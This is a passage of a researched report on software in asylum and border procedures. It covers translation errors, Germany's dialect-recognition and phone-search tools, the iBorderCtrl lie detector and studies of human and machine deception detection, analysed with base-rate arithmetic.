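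More comparisons produce more contradictions of this kind. The EUAA suggests that governments machine-translate an applicant's old file from another EU country to clarify inconsistencies between the two procedures. Suppose each file contains the same 20 checkable facts, and each translation has a 1 per cent chance of getting each fact wrong. An honest applicant who has been through two interviews, each with an interpreter, has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false contradiction. Machine-translating the first file adds 20 chances for error and raises the figure to 45 per cent. The old file can still be worth reading, but a mismatch only gives the officer a reason to ask about it and doesn't show that the applicant was dishonest.

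### Who can catch the mistake

An officer who doesn't read Dari can't catch the changed pronoun, because "we went home" is good English and the evidence against it is one letter of Dari script. Asking the software to translate the English back into Dari doesn't help. It will turn "we went" into *raftem* and then back into "we went", which looks like confirmation.

The applicant can catch the error if somebody reads the record back to her in her own language. Italian law requires the interpreter to do this, and the officer then makes corrections with her. Read-back works well against slips, because if the interpreter said "charged" by accident, the applicant will hear the Dari for "charged" and object. It works badly if the interpreter wrongly believes that the applicant's word for "held" means "charged", because the interpreter will then translate "charged" back into the word she used. The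 applicant also has to stay alert for a single vowel at the end of an interview that may have lasted three hours.

A recording preserves what the applicant said. Under EU rules described by the EUAA, applicants can comment on translation errors before the decision, and if doubt remains about what they said, the recording prevails over the written record. The agency advises using a different interpreter for the check if possible, which also addresses the problem of a misunderstood word. In early 2025, only 7 of 22 countries recorded interviews as standard practice, according to EMN Belgium's *Ad Hoc Query on the recording of personal interviews in asylum procedures*, so this safeguard is new to many officers.

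Recording is an incomplete safeguard. A sound recording of a deaf applicant's interview captures the interpreter's voice but not the applicant's signing. In Italy, applicants receive the transcript but can't get the video until the appeal is under way, so they can't use it to draft the appeal. Judges there are supposed to decide mainly from the video, but ASGI objects that they might not watch it and will not have an interpreter if they do. Without one, a judge again relies on the first interpreter's version. If the error is in the translation of a written statement, as in the American case, the recording can show only what the applicant said at the interview, so someone has to keep the original text and compare it with the translation.

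All these checks depend on somebody doubting the text, and a fluent mistake doesn't raise doubt. It would help to require a second interpreter to listen to the relevant part of the recording, or read the relevant line of the original, before an officer counts an inconsistency against an applicant. If the transcript has time markers, this would often take only minutes.

Software could also help to raise doubts about the interpretation by transcribing and translating the applicant's own speech from the recording and flagging where its version differs from the interpreter's. Many flags would be false alarms, but checking each one would take only a question to the applicant, who is still in the room. This would be hybrid intelligence in the full sense. The software would have to handle the applicant's language, which is where Norway's test failed, but it could be useful without being as good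 as an interpreter.

### Interpreters make mistakes too

Interview records can contain errors even without machine translation, since UNHCR found interpreting problems in half of the British interviews it observed. Even competent interpreters affect the evidence. Amato and Gallai (2024), in *The multiple roles of interpreters in asylum hearings in Italy*, describe interpreters as among the people who shape and reshape an applicant's testimony.

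German figures suggest that a government may know little about how accurately its asylum interpreters work. In *Fragen zum Einsatz von Dolmetscherinnen und Dolmetschern im Bundesamt für Migration* (Bundesregierung, 2024), the federal government told MPs that its asylum office had stopped working with about 1,950 interpreters since May 2017 because of professional shortcomings. Most of them had not supplied a certificate of advanced German, which does not mean they interpreted badly. The office dismissed another 34 between 2018 and late 2024 for breaking its code of conduct. It spot-checks interpreters' work, but the government's answer gives no error rate. After each interview, the applicant signs a form saying there were no difficulties in understanding. An applicant who speaks Dari can judge whether she understood the interpreter's Dari, but not whether the officer received an accurate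 German version.

The MPs asked about interpreters who deliberately mistranslate what gay applicants say or intimidate them. The government replied that participants can complain and that the office follows up complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know German may never find out that the interpreter changed her words. A program won't mistranslate out of hostility, and some applicants may find it easier to describe a rape or a forbidden relationship without someone from their own community listening. However, a program can't notice that an applicant has misunderstood a question and is too frightened to say so.

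The case for machines is strongest when no interpreter is available. In November 2024 the German office had 5,960 freelance interpreters, including 765 for Dari but only three for Bilin and two for Afar, both languages of the Horn of Africa. It reported shortages in Somali, Rundi and Kinyarwanda. Without an interpreter, the office can wait, bring in a distant one by video, or hold the interview in the applicant's second language, which German law allows if the office can reasonably expect her to know it. The government has no figures on how often that happens. An applicant who has to describe torture in halting French may well do better with a machine that handles her first language adequately. But languages with few interpreters often also have little recorded speech and text for training software, so machines may perform worst in the languages for which officers most need them.

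An Austrian research project described on Verfassungsblog concluded that translation tools meet a pressing need and may give limited support, but that the risks of AI in asylum consistently outweigh the benefits. Whether they do for translation depends on what happens after the interview. Since a wrongful refusal does more damage than a wrongful grant, an office could let officers grant protection based on a machine-interpreted interview but require a human interpreter to check the recording before any refusal. This would reserve scarce interpreters for cases where an error such as a wrong pronoun could lead to someone being sent back.

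## Germany's dialect recognition and phone analysis

An officer needs to know which country an applicant comes from to judge whether they would be in danger there. In Germany in 2025, about 65 per cent of first-time applicants had no passport or identity card, according to *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a federal government answer to MPs. Since 2017 the federal asylum office, BAMF, has used software to look for clues to applicants' origins. One program estimates an applicant's dialect from a short recording, and another searches the applicant's phone for signs of where they have lived. Unlike transcripts and summaries of what an applicant said, these tools produce separate evidence that officers can use to test the applicant's account.

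### Two minutes of speech

Scheel (2024), in *Epistemic domination by data extraction*, describes both tools, drawing on two days' observation at a Berlin reception centre in late 2019, 12 interviews with staff, and official instructions. Arabic speakers who had neither valid papers nor a match in the EU's visa database had to speak into a telephone receiver for two minutes. Staff usually asked them to describe their home town or a picture. The software compared the recording with models of several dialects and listed a probability for each. The employee who made the recording couldn't see the result. It went into the applicant's electronic file, where the officer deciding the case could open it.

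In *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2022), the government told MPs that a dialect recognition result is only a hint and has no value as proof. If it conflicts with the applicant's statements, the officer has to resolve this in the interview. If doubts remain, BAMF can in exceptional cases commission a language expert, who works from a new recording. The MPs also asked whether an applicant could demand a second test, and the government's reply mentioned no such right.

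BAMF used the software 9,923 times in 2020, 15,052 times in 2021 and 7,808 times in the first half of 2022. About half of these tests were on Syrians. At first the software recognised only five broad Arabic dialects: Levantine, Iraqi, Gulf, Egyptian and Maghrebi (north-west African). In July 2022 BAMF added Dari, Persian and Pashto.

Even a perfect dialect test would not establish nationality, because dialects cross borders. One officer gave Scheel the example of Daraa, a Syrian town near Jordan. Germany was protecting Syrians at the time but considered Jordan safe, so, the officer said, "everyone claims to come from Daraa". People on both sides of that border speak Levantine Arabic, so the software's result would support a Jordanian's false claim as much as a Syrian's true one. The result can also cast doubt on a true claim. If the woman in the protest case is an Afghan who grew up in Iran,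 she may well sound Iranian.

### From phone to report

At the Berlin centre, police searched people who had neither papers nor a visa match. They asked anyone with a phone to sign a consent form and unlock it. The consent form had little effect, because German law obliges applicants to help establish their identity, and BAMF's instructions told staff to proceed even if the applicant refused. A BAMF employee then connected the phone to a machine that copied its data, which took between five minutes and several hours.

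Software reduced the data from an applicant's phone to a report with a few tables, charts and a map. The report showed the countries with which the applicant had exchanged the most calls and messages, the languages used, the country endings of websites visited, and the places where the applicant had taken photographs. An officer could open it only after a senior colleague qualified to serve as a judge had confirmed that BAMF had no less intrusive way to establish the applicant's origin.

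Practice did not always match these rules. In *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, Mrkaja (2025) interviewed Mahmoud, a Syrian who applied for asylum in 2019. Mahmoud says an official took his phone for about half an hour although he had shown a passport, a visa and a Syrian identity card. The law allowed such searches only when applicants had no valid papers, though this is one man's account.

Most phones contained little useful information. According to official figures from 2021 cited by Scheel, only about a third of successful extractions produced a meaningful report. About 30 per cent confirmed the applicant's stated origin, and about 2 per cent refuted it. In the first half of 2023, 73.2 per cent of reports were unusable, according to Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), a Berlin law firm that represents an applicant in a complaint against BAMF. One reason is that many refugees buy a phone on the way.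 A senior officer told Scheel that a phone bought in Greece contains no location data from the owner's country.

Phone searches are also easy to evade. Officers told Scheel that applicants commonly say they have no phone or bring one that is nearly new. The 2 per cent therefore leaves out anyone who planned the deception well. It may also include honest people, since a borrowed or second-hand phone can point to the wrong country.

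BAMF defends the searches as a chance for people without papers to back up what they say. The figures partly support this, because confirmations outnumbered contradictions by about 15 to 1. But for every applicant whose phone confirmed their origin, BAMF copied the private data of two others and got nothing useful. Applicants who want to prove their origin could instead choose which photographs or messages to show the officer. According to Mrkaja, the programme cost €22 million from launch to early 2025.

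### How many warnings are correct

A dialect result counts here as a warning if it does not fit the applicant's stated origin. As with the American fraud flags, the share of warnings that are correct depends on the base rate, which here is the share of applicants who misstate their origin. If 100 of 2,000 applicants do so, or 5 per cent, and the software is right 85 per cent of the time for honest and dishonest applicants alike, it flags 85 of the 100 who misstated their origin. It also flags 15 per cent of the 1,900 honest applicants, which is 285 people. Only 85 of the 370 warnings, or 23 per cent, are correct.

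If *b* is the base rate and *a* the accuracy, the share of correct warnings is

*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)].

The government's 2022 answer gives recognition rates, which BAMF measured in tests rather than in live cases. MPs had asked for a rate for each dialect, but the government gave a single figure for all the Arabic ones. The last column applies the formula, keeping the base rate at 5 per cent:

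| Language | Training recordings | Recognition rate | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (five dialects) | 13,441 | about 85% | 23% |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 77.7% | 15% |
| Dari and Persian | 2,373 | 73.1% | 12% |

The result is especially weak for Dari and Persian. If the woman speaks Dari and the software flags her, the chance that she has misstated her origin is only about one in eight. BAMF had just introduced these models and expected training to improve them, so the rates may be higher now.

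The government has not published figures on how many applicants misstate their origin, but the phone results offer a rough substitute. If 30 per cent of reports confirmed the applicant's account and 2 per cent contradicted it, about 6 per cent of the usable reports contradicted the applicant. Using 6 per cent as the base rate raises the share of Arabic warnings that are correct to 27 per cent.

BAMF's records of live dialect tests give another estimate. In 2021, 22.5 per cent of reports on first-time applicants without passports were warnings, meaning they did not support the stated origin. With 85 per cent accuracy and a 5 per cent base rate, the figure would have been 18.5 per cent. If the software was 85 per cent accurate, about 11 per cent of applicants must have misstated their origin, and 40 per cent of warnings were correct. If only 6 per cent misstated it, the software must have flagged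 about 19 per cent of honest applicants, and 23 per cent of warnings were correct. The official figures don't show which case is closer to reality, but in both, most warnings concerned people who had told the truth.

This calculation treats every unsupportive report as a warning, although some may have been inconclusive. It also treats the recognition rate as a measure of how well the software detects false claims. That overstates the software's ability, because it can name a Jordanian's dialect correctly and still miss the false claim to be Syrian. When MPs asked for error rates, the government replied that none existed because the results are only hints. But officers need to know how often a hint is wrong to decide how much weight to give it.

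A favourable result is much more likely to be correct than an unfavourable one. In the example, 1,630 applicants get a favourable result, and 1,615 of them, or 99 per cent, are honest. Most of this accuracy comes from the base rate, since an officer who believed everyone without any test would be right 95 per cent of the time. Still, officers can more safely use the software to settle a doubt in the applicant's favour than to refuse a claim.

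### Some nationalities get far more warnings

The overall rate hides large differences. These are the shares of reports that did not support the applicant's stated origin:

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | January–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 9.1% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
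| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | not given | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| All | 21.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

The Moroccan figures show that the software does not wrongly flag 15 per cent of every group. Only 3 per cent of all Moroccans got an unsupportive report, so the share among honest Moroccans can't have been much higher. The software seems to recognise Maghrebi speech well, and people had little reason to pretend to be Moroccan, since Germany grants few Moroccans protection.

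The Syrian figure is harder to explain. Syrians were very likely to receive protection in those years, which gave other Arabic speakers a reason to claim Syrian nationality. But some eastern Syrians speak a dialect close to Iraqi Arabic, and many Syrian Kurds speak Arabic as a second language. BAMF had no Kurdish model in 2022, although it was planning one. An officer who assumed that every unsupportive report on a Syrian was evidence of a false claim would wrongly disbelieve many of these people.

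The figures for Sudan point more clearly to a fault in the software. None of the five dialects it recognises is Sudanese, so it has to match an honest Sudanese applicant to a neighbouring dialect. Yemen has no dialect model either, but its sudden rise may be partly due to chance. The government gave no case numbers, and the percentages could come from a group as small as 18 people.

BAMF could measure how often the software wrongly flags honest applicants by checking its results for people who later produce a genuine passport. BAMF knows the right answer for these applicants, whereas it rarely knows whether an asylum decision as a whole was right. It could publish the results by nationality. People who can obtain a passport may differ from those who can't, but the comparison would still be far better than a single test score. BAMF once expected evaluation results by the second quarter of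 2018. In July 2022, BAMF (2022) wrote in reply to an information request that an evaluation was "still planned".

### What officers do with a clue

Scheel's interviewees did not think highly of the tools. One officer called dialect results "a rough compass" that was too imprecise for difficult cases. But even an imprecise clue can change an interview. Another officer said such clues "can be used to confront and corner a person in the hearing".

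An officer whom Scheel calls R described the case of a woman who said she belonged to the Armenian minority in Turkmenistan and had never been to Armenia, although her husband came from there. R already doubted her and had her phone analysed. The report showed many contacts in Armenia and none in Turkmenistan. R then booked a Turkmen interpreter and asked her about the country's presidents, musical instruments and geography. He asked her to explain the Armenian contacts only towards the end of the interview. He rejected her claim because she spoke no Turkmen, knew almost nothing about the country and, he concluded given the phone data, must be an Armenian citizen. A Berlin court upheld the decision and cited more than 20 contacts in Armenia.

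BAMF's rules describe such reports as clues, yet this one was among the reasons for a refusal. The contacts contradicted her statement that she had no ties to Armenia, but they were weak evidence of citizenship, because an ethnic Armenian with an Armenian husband would probably have contacts there whatever her nationality. Her failure to say where the capital of Turkmenistan was is more persuasive, and R didn't need her phone to discover it.

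Some critics see tools like these as the start of automated asylum decisions. Anna Biselli wrote in 2017 that "decision-making on refugees' fates is increasingly delegated to machines". Scheel disagrees, because officers choose which results to use and when to reveal them, decide what they prove, and write the reasons for the decision. Scheel argues that the tools even strengthen officers' authority, because officers present themselves as having the skill to turn a vague clue into legal evidence.

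R's case supports Scheel on who decides, but it is weaker evidence about how much the software influences the decision. Scheel relied largely on officers' descriptions of their own work, and officers have reason to present themselves as in charge. Nobody compared their decisions with and without the reports. An officer with full authority can still be influenced by the software if a warning determines which applicants have to answer questions about musical instruments and which ones the officer simply believes.

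Officers would have to judge applicants very accurately in the interview to correct the software's mistakes. In the earlier example, the software flagged 285 honest applicants and 85 who had misstated their origin. Suppose officers judge four out of five people in each group correctly, which would be good given how poorly people detect lies. They would rightly disbelieve 68 people and wrongly disbelieve 57, so nearly half of those they disbelieved would be honest. Officers may do worse if they give the software's warning too much weight or start the interview expecting a lie.

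Scheel's main objection to the tools is that BAMF treats the word of someone without papers as worthless until a document or a machine confirms it, and then uses that person's own voice and phone against them. Scheel calls this "epistemic domination" and concludes that the tools should not exist. The argument is too broad in one respect, because any system that protects some nationalities and not others has to check nationality somehow. It is more convincing about secrecy. R said that applicants usually don't know what BAMF has copied, and that officers ask very specific questions to give the impression that they already know everything. This may push a liar to confess, but it also puts pressure on an honest person who can't see the data and so can't explain it, for example by pointing out that the phone used to belong to a cousin.

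One solution would be to let applicants give their account first, then show them the full report and give them time to respond before the decision. R could still have compared the woman's account with her phone, and she could have explained each contact.

### The 2023 ruling and its aftermath

In 2019 BAMF rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim, citing the report on her phone, and she challenged the search in court. In June 2021 the Berlin administrative court ruled that the order to unlock her phone was disproportionate, because BAMF had milder ways to establish her origin. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the ruling on 16 February 2023. According to Jentsch Rechtsanwälte, the court held that copying the data was already part of the analysis and a serious intrusion, so BAMF had to consider milder means before copying it. Mrkaja reports that the court did not decide whether the searches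 also broke European data protection law, because they had already broken German law.

In February 2024 Germany changed the law to separate copying phone data from analysing it. BAMF may analyse the data only if milder means won't work, but it may copy a phone whenever that is necessary because the applicant has no suitable proof of identity. Jentsch Rechtsanwälte call this an attempt to get around the ruling, since BAMF can collect the data at registration and keep it in case it becomes useful. The firm is arguing its client's side, but the federal data protection commissioner partly agrees. The commissioner's office told Mrkaja that blanket copying "in reserve", without a test of proportionality, was unlawful. In 2025 it proposed to reprimand BAMF over the firm's complaint, though the firm wanted it to ban the searches altogether.

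BAMF now searches far fewer phones than the law seems to allow. It copied 576 devices in all of 2025, compared with the nearly 7,000 that a Bundestag paper reports for the first seven months of 2018. Officers asked for access to 330 of the 2025 reports and analysed 324. The German government says officers now decide case by case whether to copy a phone. It describes the process as resource-intensive but doesn't say whether cost, the ruling or the commissioner caused the change. It gave no results for the 324 reports, although MPs had asked for them, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining searches are more useful than the old ones.

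Searching phones only when there is a specific doubt could well make the warnings more reliable, because it raises the base rate, the share of tested applicants who have misstated their origin. Suppose that 30 per cent of the applicants whom officers have good reason to doubt have done so. If the test is right 85 per cent of the time, 71 per cent of its warnings would be correct, compared with 23 per cent when BAMF tests everyone and the base rate is 5 per cent. The court's requirement to try milder means first was meant to protect privacy, but it can also make the evidence more reliable. This works only if the doubts are well founded. If officers' hunches are no better than chance, the base rate stays at 5 per cent and most warnings are still wrong.

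The rule also makes dialect tests more important, since Jentsch Rechtsanwälte name a speech sample as one of the milder means. A false dialect warning could therefore lead an officer to ask for a phone search. If the phone then shows many calls to Iran, where the woman grew up, the warning and the calls will both seem to show that she is Iranian. Both would have the same innocent explanation, her upbringing there, so the officer should not count them as independent evidence.

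The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), an interior ministry draft law dated 25 June 2026, would give BAMF another source of clues by letting it use software to compare applicants' statements with personal data on the public internet. BAMF could do this only if it had justified doubts about a statement that mattered to the decision and needed the comparison to resolve them. Staff would have to assess every result themselves, document it and delete the data once they no longer needed it. They would remain fully responsible for the decision.

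The comparison would also produce errors. Many people share a name, and an Arabic or Dari name can have several spellings in Latin letters, so the software might find someone else's profile. An applicant who fears her government may also have posted under a false name or given a false location.

The draft would also allow BAMF to train AI systems on data from asylum cases. BAMF has already trained its Arabic models partly on its own anonymised recordings, and more recordings could help with the dialects the software handles badly. But if BAMF labels each recording with the origin the officer decided on, Sudanese applicants whom officers wrongly disbelieved will be labelled as non-Sudanese, and the software will be trained on those errors. The draft requires authorities to ensure that no "discriminatory algorithms" develop, but it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require BAMF to publish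 error rates by nationality.

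## Automated lie detection and officers who can overrule it

Germany's software tests one part of an applicant's account, where they come from. A lie detector is meant to judge whether the person is being honest, which is closer to what an officer does when assessing credibility. The closest thing to a real trial of an automated interview was iBorderCtrl, an EU research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, but its developers built it for travellers at land borders, not for asylum claims. The experiments on people who can overrule a lie detector used paid volunteers reading short texts. None of the error rates in this section comes from real asylum cases.

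### A border guard on a screen

Under the iBorderCtrl design, a traveller from outside the EU would register before the trip and answer questions from an animated border guard on a screen while a webcam filmed their face. Software would score the video for deceit, and a human guard at the crossing would receive the score. The EU contributed €4.5 million, according to *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, a page by Patrick Breyer, the politician who later sued over the project. Security agencies in Hungary, Latvia and Greece took part.

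The Intercept (2019) reported that the test was voluntary and that the pilot was due to end that August. Guards could turn away travellers they considered dangerous, and most of those travellers would never know whether the avatar test had contributed to the decision. A reporter who took the test saw the result only after filing a request under European privacy law.

The design could make its own errors worse, because the avatar would change its attitude from one question to the next according to the traveller's score so far. If the software misclassified nervousness as deceit and the avatar became sterner, an honest traveller might become more nervous and score worse on the next question.

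### Thirty-two people and a suitcase

The main published evidence for the lie detector is a laboratory test by its developers, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. The paper's abstract mentions 30 participants, but its data cover 32. Fifteen of them packed a suitcase with holiday items and answered 13 questions truthfully. Each of the other 17 got a false name, a short life history and an invented relative, and a researcher's accomplice hid something forbidden in their suitcase, such as soap powder that stood for drugs. The avatar wasn't finished, so a researcher controlled a still picture of a uniformed guard, which asked the questions in a synthetic voice.

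The software tracked 38 features, such as whether the left eye was half closed, and gave each second of usable video a score *d* between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). It then averaged the scores over the *n* usable seconds of an answer:

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*.

The system classified an answer as a lie if its average score was 0.05 or more, as the truth if it was −0.05 or less, and as unknown if it was in between. An answer that averaged 0.06 was therefore classified as a lie, although the scale runs to 1, and that classification could depend on a single usable second.

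When the developers trained and tested the software on different seconds of video from the same people, it was correct about 97 per cent of the time. That figure is of little use at a border, where the software has never seen the traveller. For a fairer test, they held back one liar and one honest person, trained the software on the other 30, and repeated this with nine randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent for the liars and 76 per cent for the honest participants, with individual results ranging from 10 to 100 per cent.

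These averages come from only 18 people. For 13 of them, the software was right about more than half of the interview. If that counts as judging a person correctly, tossing a coin for each person would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

The sample was also unbalanced. Only three of the 15 honest participants were women, compared with seven of the 17 liars, so the software could have learned to associate women's faces with lying. The individual results are consistent with this. The only honest woman in the nine tests got the worst score of any honest participant, 38 per cent, while lying women averaged 87 per cent and lying men 57. Nine tests are far too few to establish or rule out a bias. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little data and that the imbalance might have affected the results.

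Another problem is that the liars had to recall an invented identity, while the honest participants only had to give their own names. The software may have detected the effort of remembering. An asylum applicant trying to recall the date of an arrest makes the same effort. An applicant who fled the police may also react strongly to a uniformed guard, even when telling the truth.

Even if the 75 per cent figure held at a real border, most warnings could still be wrong. If 5 per cent of people lied, the same rate used earlier for the German dialect test, about six in seven warnings would concern honest people.

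Press coverage, such as Defense One's *European Countries to Test AI Border Guards* (2018), connected iBorderCtrl with the psychologist Paul Ekman's work on micro-expressions, brief facial expressions that are supposed to reveal hidden emotion. The developers did not find that research persuasive as a basis for border checks. Their software looks for combinations of much smaller movements, without a theory of why a liar would make them. It therefore doesn't depend on a disputed theory, but a guard can't explain to a traveller why it classified them as lying.

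### The lawsuit

Breyer, a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, asked the EU's research agency for documents about the project's ethics, legality and results. The agency released some in January 2019 and withheld the rest, and Breyer sued in March. According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the EU's General Court partly annulled the agency's decision in December 2021 because the agency hadn't fully examined the request for documents on the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out. The court still let the agency withhold some information to protect the participants' commercial interests, and the Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

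The General Court had dismissed concerns about fundamental rights partly because the project's rules obliged participants to respect those rights. On appeal, the Court of Justice corrected this part of the reasoning, saying that such an obligation doesn't show that anyone complied with it and so can't justify withholding documents that would let outsiders check. The same objection applies when a government answers questions about asylum software by citing its rule that officers must read all the evidence.

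Neither court decided whether the lie detector worked or was lawful. The 2021 ruling was about access to documents and made no finding of harm, although the lawyer Petra Molnar said it "highlights the risky nature of border tech experiments" in a comment published by the campaign group EDRi (*European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*). There is no public record of a European country adopting the lie detector after the pilot.

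AVATAR, an earlier American system, had a slightly closer connection to asylum. The Department of Homeland Security began funding it, a kiosk with a virtual interviewer, in 2008. After trials in 2011 and 2012, its research team suggested using it for asylum and refugee applications, according to Best Practice AI, a website that collects examples of AI in use. Several airports tried it in 2013, but Defense One reports that it never went nationwide. One researcher said that the system was "always consistently above human accuracy", but people are poor at detecting lies.

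Another team tested an avatar on people who had committed a mock crime. The abstract of *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (2016) reports that skin sensors confirmed arousal during the interviews. But truthful people can show arousal too, especially when they are describing torture.

### How well people and programs detect lies

People who judge statements without aid are right about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, according to a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). Police officers and other professionals do little better. People also tend to believe what they hear, which researchers call truth bias, so they recognise true statements more often than lies.

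Programs that analyse text do better on average. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models and estimated their accuracy at 74.4 per cent. Loconte and colleagues think this may be close to a ceiling, at least with current research methods. Trained people who score a statement for features such as detail reach about 70 per cent.

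The average includes many tasks that are nothing like an interview. More than 40 per cent of the research reports used fake reviews, and 82 per cent used English texts. In a popular collection of hotel reviews, only the honest reviewers had stayed at the hotel, so a program could score well by recognising who knew the place. For offline laboratory experiments, which include face-to-face interviews, the estimated accuracy was 62 per cent, with a margin of error that includes chance. Accuracy fell by almost five percentage points when researchers tested a program on a different collection of statements, and some earlier programs dropped to chance on a new topic.

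Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical programs in the same analysis. That result is already dated, because the literature search ended in March 2025 and most of the language models were given instructions but not trained for the task. Newer tests are no more encouraging. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four language models 700 statements, with and without extracts from research on seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time without the extracts and 54.5 per cent with them.

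The extracts did change how often the models classified statements as true. With texts on "truth-default theory", which holds that most communication is honest, the models classified 88 per cent of statements as true. The figure fell to 32 per cent with texts on the "verifiability approach", which assumes that honest people offer details someone else could check. The woman in the protest case might refuse to name the friends who marched with her, because they still live in the country she fled, and a program following this approach would count that against her.

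Results varied as widely in other tests. In experiments by Markowitz and others, described by Michigan State University (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged people in several kinds of recording. The abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, reports that the model classified most people who talked about their friends as honest, but more than three-quarters of those questioned about cheating as lying. On a set of interviews that people judge correctly over 70 per cent of the time, its accuracy was 15.9 per cent when the proportion of liars was realistic. A program can score that low if it classifies most people as lying when most are honest. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found the opposite fault in eight other models, which were more likely than people to judge a statement truthful. Some of the more advanced ones recognised truths well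 but missed many lies.

These studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But even a much better model can't find a sign of lying that the text doesn't contain. This limit also applies to general chatbots, and British inspectors found officers using ChatGPT improperly in asylum work. An officer who pastes in a transcript and asks whether it sounds true will get a confident, well-written answer that may depend mostly on how the question was worded.

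### When people can overrule the machine

In theory, an officer could correct a lie detector's mistakes. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested this idea with 1,640 short statements about people's plans for the next week. Some writers described their own plans, and the others pretended that someone else's plan was theirs. A program learned to tell the truthful statements from the deceptive ones by counting words in 93 categories.

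The researchers then asked 586 people to judge 325 statements that the program had not trained on, using a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". One group's slider started in the middle. A second group's started at the program's score and could be moved anywhere, while a third group could move it only ten points from that score. The program alone was right 69 per cent of the time, and people alone were right half the time. When people could overrule the program freely, accuracy fell to 51 per cent. With the ten-point limit, it was 67 per cent, so even small adjustments didn't help. *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

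People who could overrule the program agreed with it on only 47 per cent of statements, about as often as two unrelated guesses would match. They apparently ignored it, an understandable mistake because nobody had told them how accurate it was. They also didn't help with the statements the program classified with the least confidence, where a second opinion should have been most useful.

Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. The table instead weights them nine to one, the ratio implied by a one-in-ten threshold. It treats every doubted statement as if it led to a refusal. The last row shows results for a hypothetical judge who believes everyone.

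| Who judged | Accuracy | Honest people doubted, per 100 | Liars believed, per 100 | Loss at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 40 | 24 | 384 |
| People alone | 50% | 22 | 76 | 274 |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 24 | 75 | 291 |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 26 | 40 | 274 |
| Someone who believes everyone | 50% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

On this measure the program does worst, because it doubts 40 of every 100 honest people. The people who "impaired" it by overruling it reduced the loss, but only by believing more people, honest or not. Believing everyone would have done better than any of the judges. If doubting an honest person counts as nine times worse than believing a liar, an accusation must be right more than 90 per cent of the time to justify a refusal by itself. The program's accusations were right about 66 per cent of the time. Real officers have other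 evidence, so they need not believe everyone, but a detector this inaccurate adds too little to decide a claim.

Truth bias may also be weaker in an asylum office than among volunteers reading about weekend plans. If there is a "culture of disbelief", as Verfassungsblog's essay argues, officers would more often overrule the program when it classifies an applicant as honest, and the combination would produce more wrongful refusals. These experiments did not test asylum officers, so they can't show which way officers would err.

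### More willing to accuse

People are usually reluctant to call someone a liar, partly because a false accusation does harm and the accuser may have to answer for it. They could be less reluctant if some of the blame fell on a machine. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 2,040 people, each of whom read one statement about someone's weekend plans. They earned a bonus for judging it correctly, and the writer could lose money if they called it a lie. They knew that half the statements in the collection were lies.

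The algorithm was right 67 per cent of the time. It recognised 81 per cent of lies but only 53 per cent of true statements, so it wrongly labelled the statements of nearly half of the honest writers as lies. Without the algorithm, people were right 46 per cent of the time and accused 19 per cent of all writers of lying.

Von Schenk and colleagues showed the algorithm's verdict to everyone in one group, which raised the accusation rate to 30 per cent. In another group, people could buy the verdict for five pence. About a third did, and 58 per cent of these buyers accused the writer of lying. When the verdict was "lie", 85 per cent of the buyers followed it, compared with 40 per cent of the people who received it without asking.

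To test whether the buyers were simply more suspicious people, the researchers let another group ask for the verdict and then told them it was unavailable. Only 28 per cent of those who had asked accused the writer, compared with 58 per cent of the buyers. Since chance decided who got an answer, the verdict itself must account for most of the difference.

A higher accusation rate isn't necessarily bad if the extra accusations are correct. The published percentages can be turned back into numbers of people, with 510 in each group:

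| Group | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| People could buy the verdict | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Showing the verdict to everyone produced 54 more correct accusations and only three more false ones, because people often refused to follow an accusation they had not asked for. When people could choose whether to see it, false accusations rose by 21. Chance could explain part of the difference between the two groups. Still, the result is a reason for caution about systems that let officers choose whether to open a machine's report, as BAMF does with dialect results. The officers who open it may be those most inclined to follow it, and they may open it only when they already doubt the applicant.

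Von Schenk and colleagues mention that Frontex, the EU border agency, has pilot-tested algorithms on asylum seekers, but they give no details of the software or its results.

### Confident verdicts and bad advice

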